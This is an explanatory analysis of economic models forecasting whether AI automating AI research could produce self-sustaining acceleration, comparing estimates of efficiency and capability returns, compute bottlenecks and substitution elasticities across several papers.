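These definitions differ from ordinary usage. If a new model writes better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable, and so would Forethought. Tadepalli counts the change as a gain in efficiency, assuming that one excellent piece of work can replace several adequate ones of the same kind. Even an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. Capability rises only when AI takes over a task that previously required a person.

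Efficiency alone can't sustain an acceleration. Suppose research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI can do 90% of them. Even if AI labour were free and unlimited, the human staff could at best concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research would go ten times as fast. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on others, the limit is higher but still finite, at about 370-fold with Tadepalli's baseline figure for this substitution.

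Improving AI's capability alone also fails to make progress self-accelerating. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. Its research capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. Each newly automated task spreads the same chips more thinly, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns:

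efficiency returns = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research input)

capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

Here σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. At 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and substitution gets easier as σ approaches 1. With compute and staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the lower return determines the long-run acceleration.

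### The inputs and the result

No one has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none that take longer. To calculate how much more research a longer horizon automates, Tadepalli also needs to know how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. A curve fitted to the lengths of METR's tasks implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still do 10% of the work, one doubling leaves 4% and a second leaves 1.6%.

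The full calculation uses six inputs, with growth rates in log points per year:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research input (staff at leading companies) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth that comes from software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, the steepness of the task-length curve | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
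| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The baselines give:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Both are above 1, but efficiency only just passes. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from their ranges:

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
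| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. An analyst who chose narrower or wider ranges would get a different share without learning anything new about AI.

The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns also rests on weak evidence. The value of k comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR chose them to test models rather than to represent the work a researcher does in a week. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour lowers k to 0.52 and reduces the estimate of capability returns to about 1.4. That is still above the baseline estimate of efficiency returns, which supports Tadepalli's more robust finding that efficiency is probably the bottleneck, as it had the lower returns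 in 80% of draws.

The growth rate of efficiency is therefore the most valuable input to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw produces a self-sustaining acceleration, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

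### Substituting other measures of efficiency

Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The fall in the cost of running models gets half the weight. The other three get a sixth each: the fall in pretraining compute, the part of that fall that doesn't depend on scale, and the fall in compute for image recognition.

The next table illustrates what happens if a forecaster uses only one measure. It is not one of Tadepalli's results. The last row adds MIRI's 60-fold estimate, which Tadepalli doesn't use. The final column replaces the staff growth rate of 0.86 with 1.15, Tadepalli's rate when compute for experiments also counts as a research input.

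| Meaning of efficiency | Growth, log points per year | Returns, staff only | Returns, staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining gains that are the same at every scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| All gains in pretraining compute | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Cost of running a model of fixed performance | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Training compute needed to catch up | 4.09 | 4.76 | 3.56 |

The same formula can therefore predict that progress will almost stop or that it will explode. The amount of compute needed to run a model fits Tadepalli's definition best, because a company with a fixed number of chips can run more AI researchers only if each one needs less compute. The catch-up rate fits badly, because it measures training and includes gains from distillation.

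The figure of 0.09 doesn't fit the definition either, because it also measures training, but it is a useful warning about gains that depend on growing compute. The estimate for running costs could include some of these gains too. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, for instance by training a small model for much longer, and a company with fixed compute could do less of this.

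Even the best-fitting measure leaves it uncertain whether progress would accelerate itself. Its 90% interval runs from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold a year, and dividing these growth rates by staff growth gives returns between 0.5 and 2.2.

The result also depends on whose research counts. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, but Tadepalli cites growth of only 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector. Using the sector's growth would raise the baseline efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. This is defensible because leading companies also use outside ideas, but a company's own staff seems the better measure for forecasting what it could do alone.

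### A threshold on a capability index

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gets a less favourable result from a single measure of capability, the ECI. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per log point of efficiency) > 1

The paper sets the returns to research at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates the last term at 6.5 points. The product then exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

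To estimate the actual effect, the paper uses an Anthropic survey in which engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The best models had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was unclear and perhaps close to zero. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is also very likely too high.

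But the gain may have been uneven. If the last eight of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 19% a point, above the threshold. According to the paper, the effect is probably growing. In its note, METR calls the calibration very loose and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

This calculation also assumes that equal steps on the ECI are comparable. Tadepalli's capability returns replace that assumption with assumptions about task lengths.

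### If better algorithms require more compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the same idea-production equation but defines research input, R, as compute for experiments alone. If compute stops growing, R is constant, and progress in algorithms slows for any positive β. Better AI researchers don't change this result, because the equation doesn't include researchers. The paper therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption, as its authors acknowledge, so its forecasts aren't evidence against it.

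A forecast can depend heavily on compute. In the model, more compute lengthens time horizons directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. Halving the growth of compute, measured in log points, also halves the growth of time horizons. For example, if a company went from quadrupling its compute each year to doubling it, time horizons that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

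The paper tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied compute but kept the methods much the same. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, although it flattened slightly for the largest models.

Using OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

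The forecast changed only slightly in a check that included contributions from human researchers. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast changed much more in a check that let the benefit of compute shrink as models got larger, which raised the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The forecast dates from November 2025, and its baseline already looks slow. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the time horizon of public models would grow from 27 hours to a working month, about 170 hours, by the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A compute slowdown would then mainly affect later milestones.

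### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model has the opposite gap, since it omits compute for experiments. Tadepalli calls this compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a full account of compute.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) suggests how much this could matter. If research input is compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3), as the split of research spending suggests, then doubling the number of AI researchers with compute fixed multiplies research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The returns to research would then have to be above 3, not 1, for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's figures for one company imply returns of about 0.96 (algorithm growth of 1.1 divided by input growth of 1.15), less than a third of what would be needed.

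This calculation assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought argues that they do. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

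But some questions may need experiments near the size of the largest models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A company that could run only small experiments might never discover them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute, they got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means companies can replace one with the other fairly easily. When they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models, the estimate was about zero, which means extra researchers are of no use without extra compute. The estimates differ because of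 how they defined an experiment, and data from four companies can't show which definition is right.

A bottleneck also doesn't have to limit progress immediately. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) examines a formula in which labour and compute are moderately hard to substitute for each other. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That rules out endless acceleration, but a 30-fold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into four months.

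### Constant elasticities and changed conditions

The calculations so far mostly treat quantities such as β and σ as constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains why AI could instead cause a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Another tenfold improvement cuts it from 55 to 50.5, a gain of only 9%. An analyst who measured the returns during the first improvement would greatly overestimate the gain from the second.

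Constant values could also make a forecast too cautious. In Tadepalli's model, the human share of research keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so some task always remains a potential bottleneck. METR's *Notes* lists Kwa's forecast that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. If AI then automated the last 1%, that bottleneck would disappear, and Tadepalli says a different model would be needed.

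Forethought's best guess for the returns to software research is between 1 and 4, based largely on periods when compute was growing quickly. It halves this estimate, to between 0.5 and 2, to allow for fixed compute. The adjustment is a judgement, because no leading company has yet tried to improve its models for years without more compute.

Tadepalli's inputs also cover different periods. The staff growth figure covers the years since late 2022, the fall in running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the pretraining estimate starts in 2012. Dividing one growth rate by another gives the true returns only if both rates were steady throughout.

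Staff counts are also becoming a worse measure of research input. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose efficiency improves by 1.17 log points a year and staff grows by 0.86, but AI researchers raise the growth of total research input to 1.5. An analyst who counted only people would calculate returns of 1.36 and forecast an acceleration, but the true figure would be 0.78.
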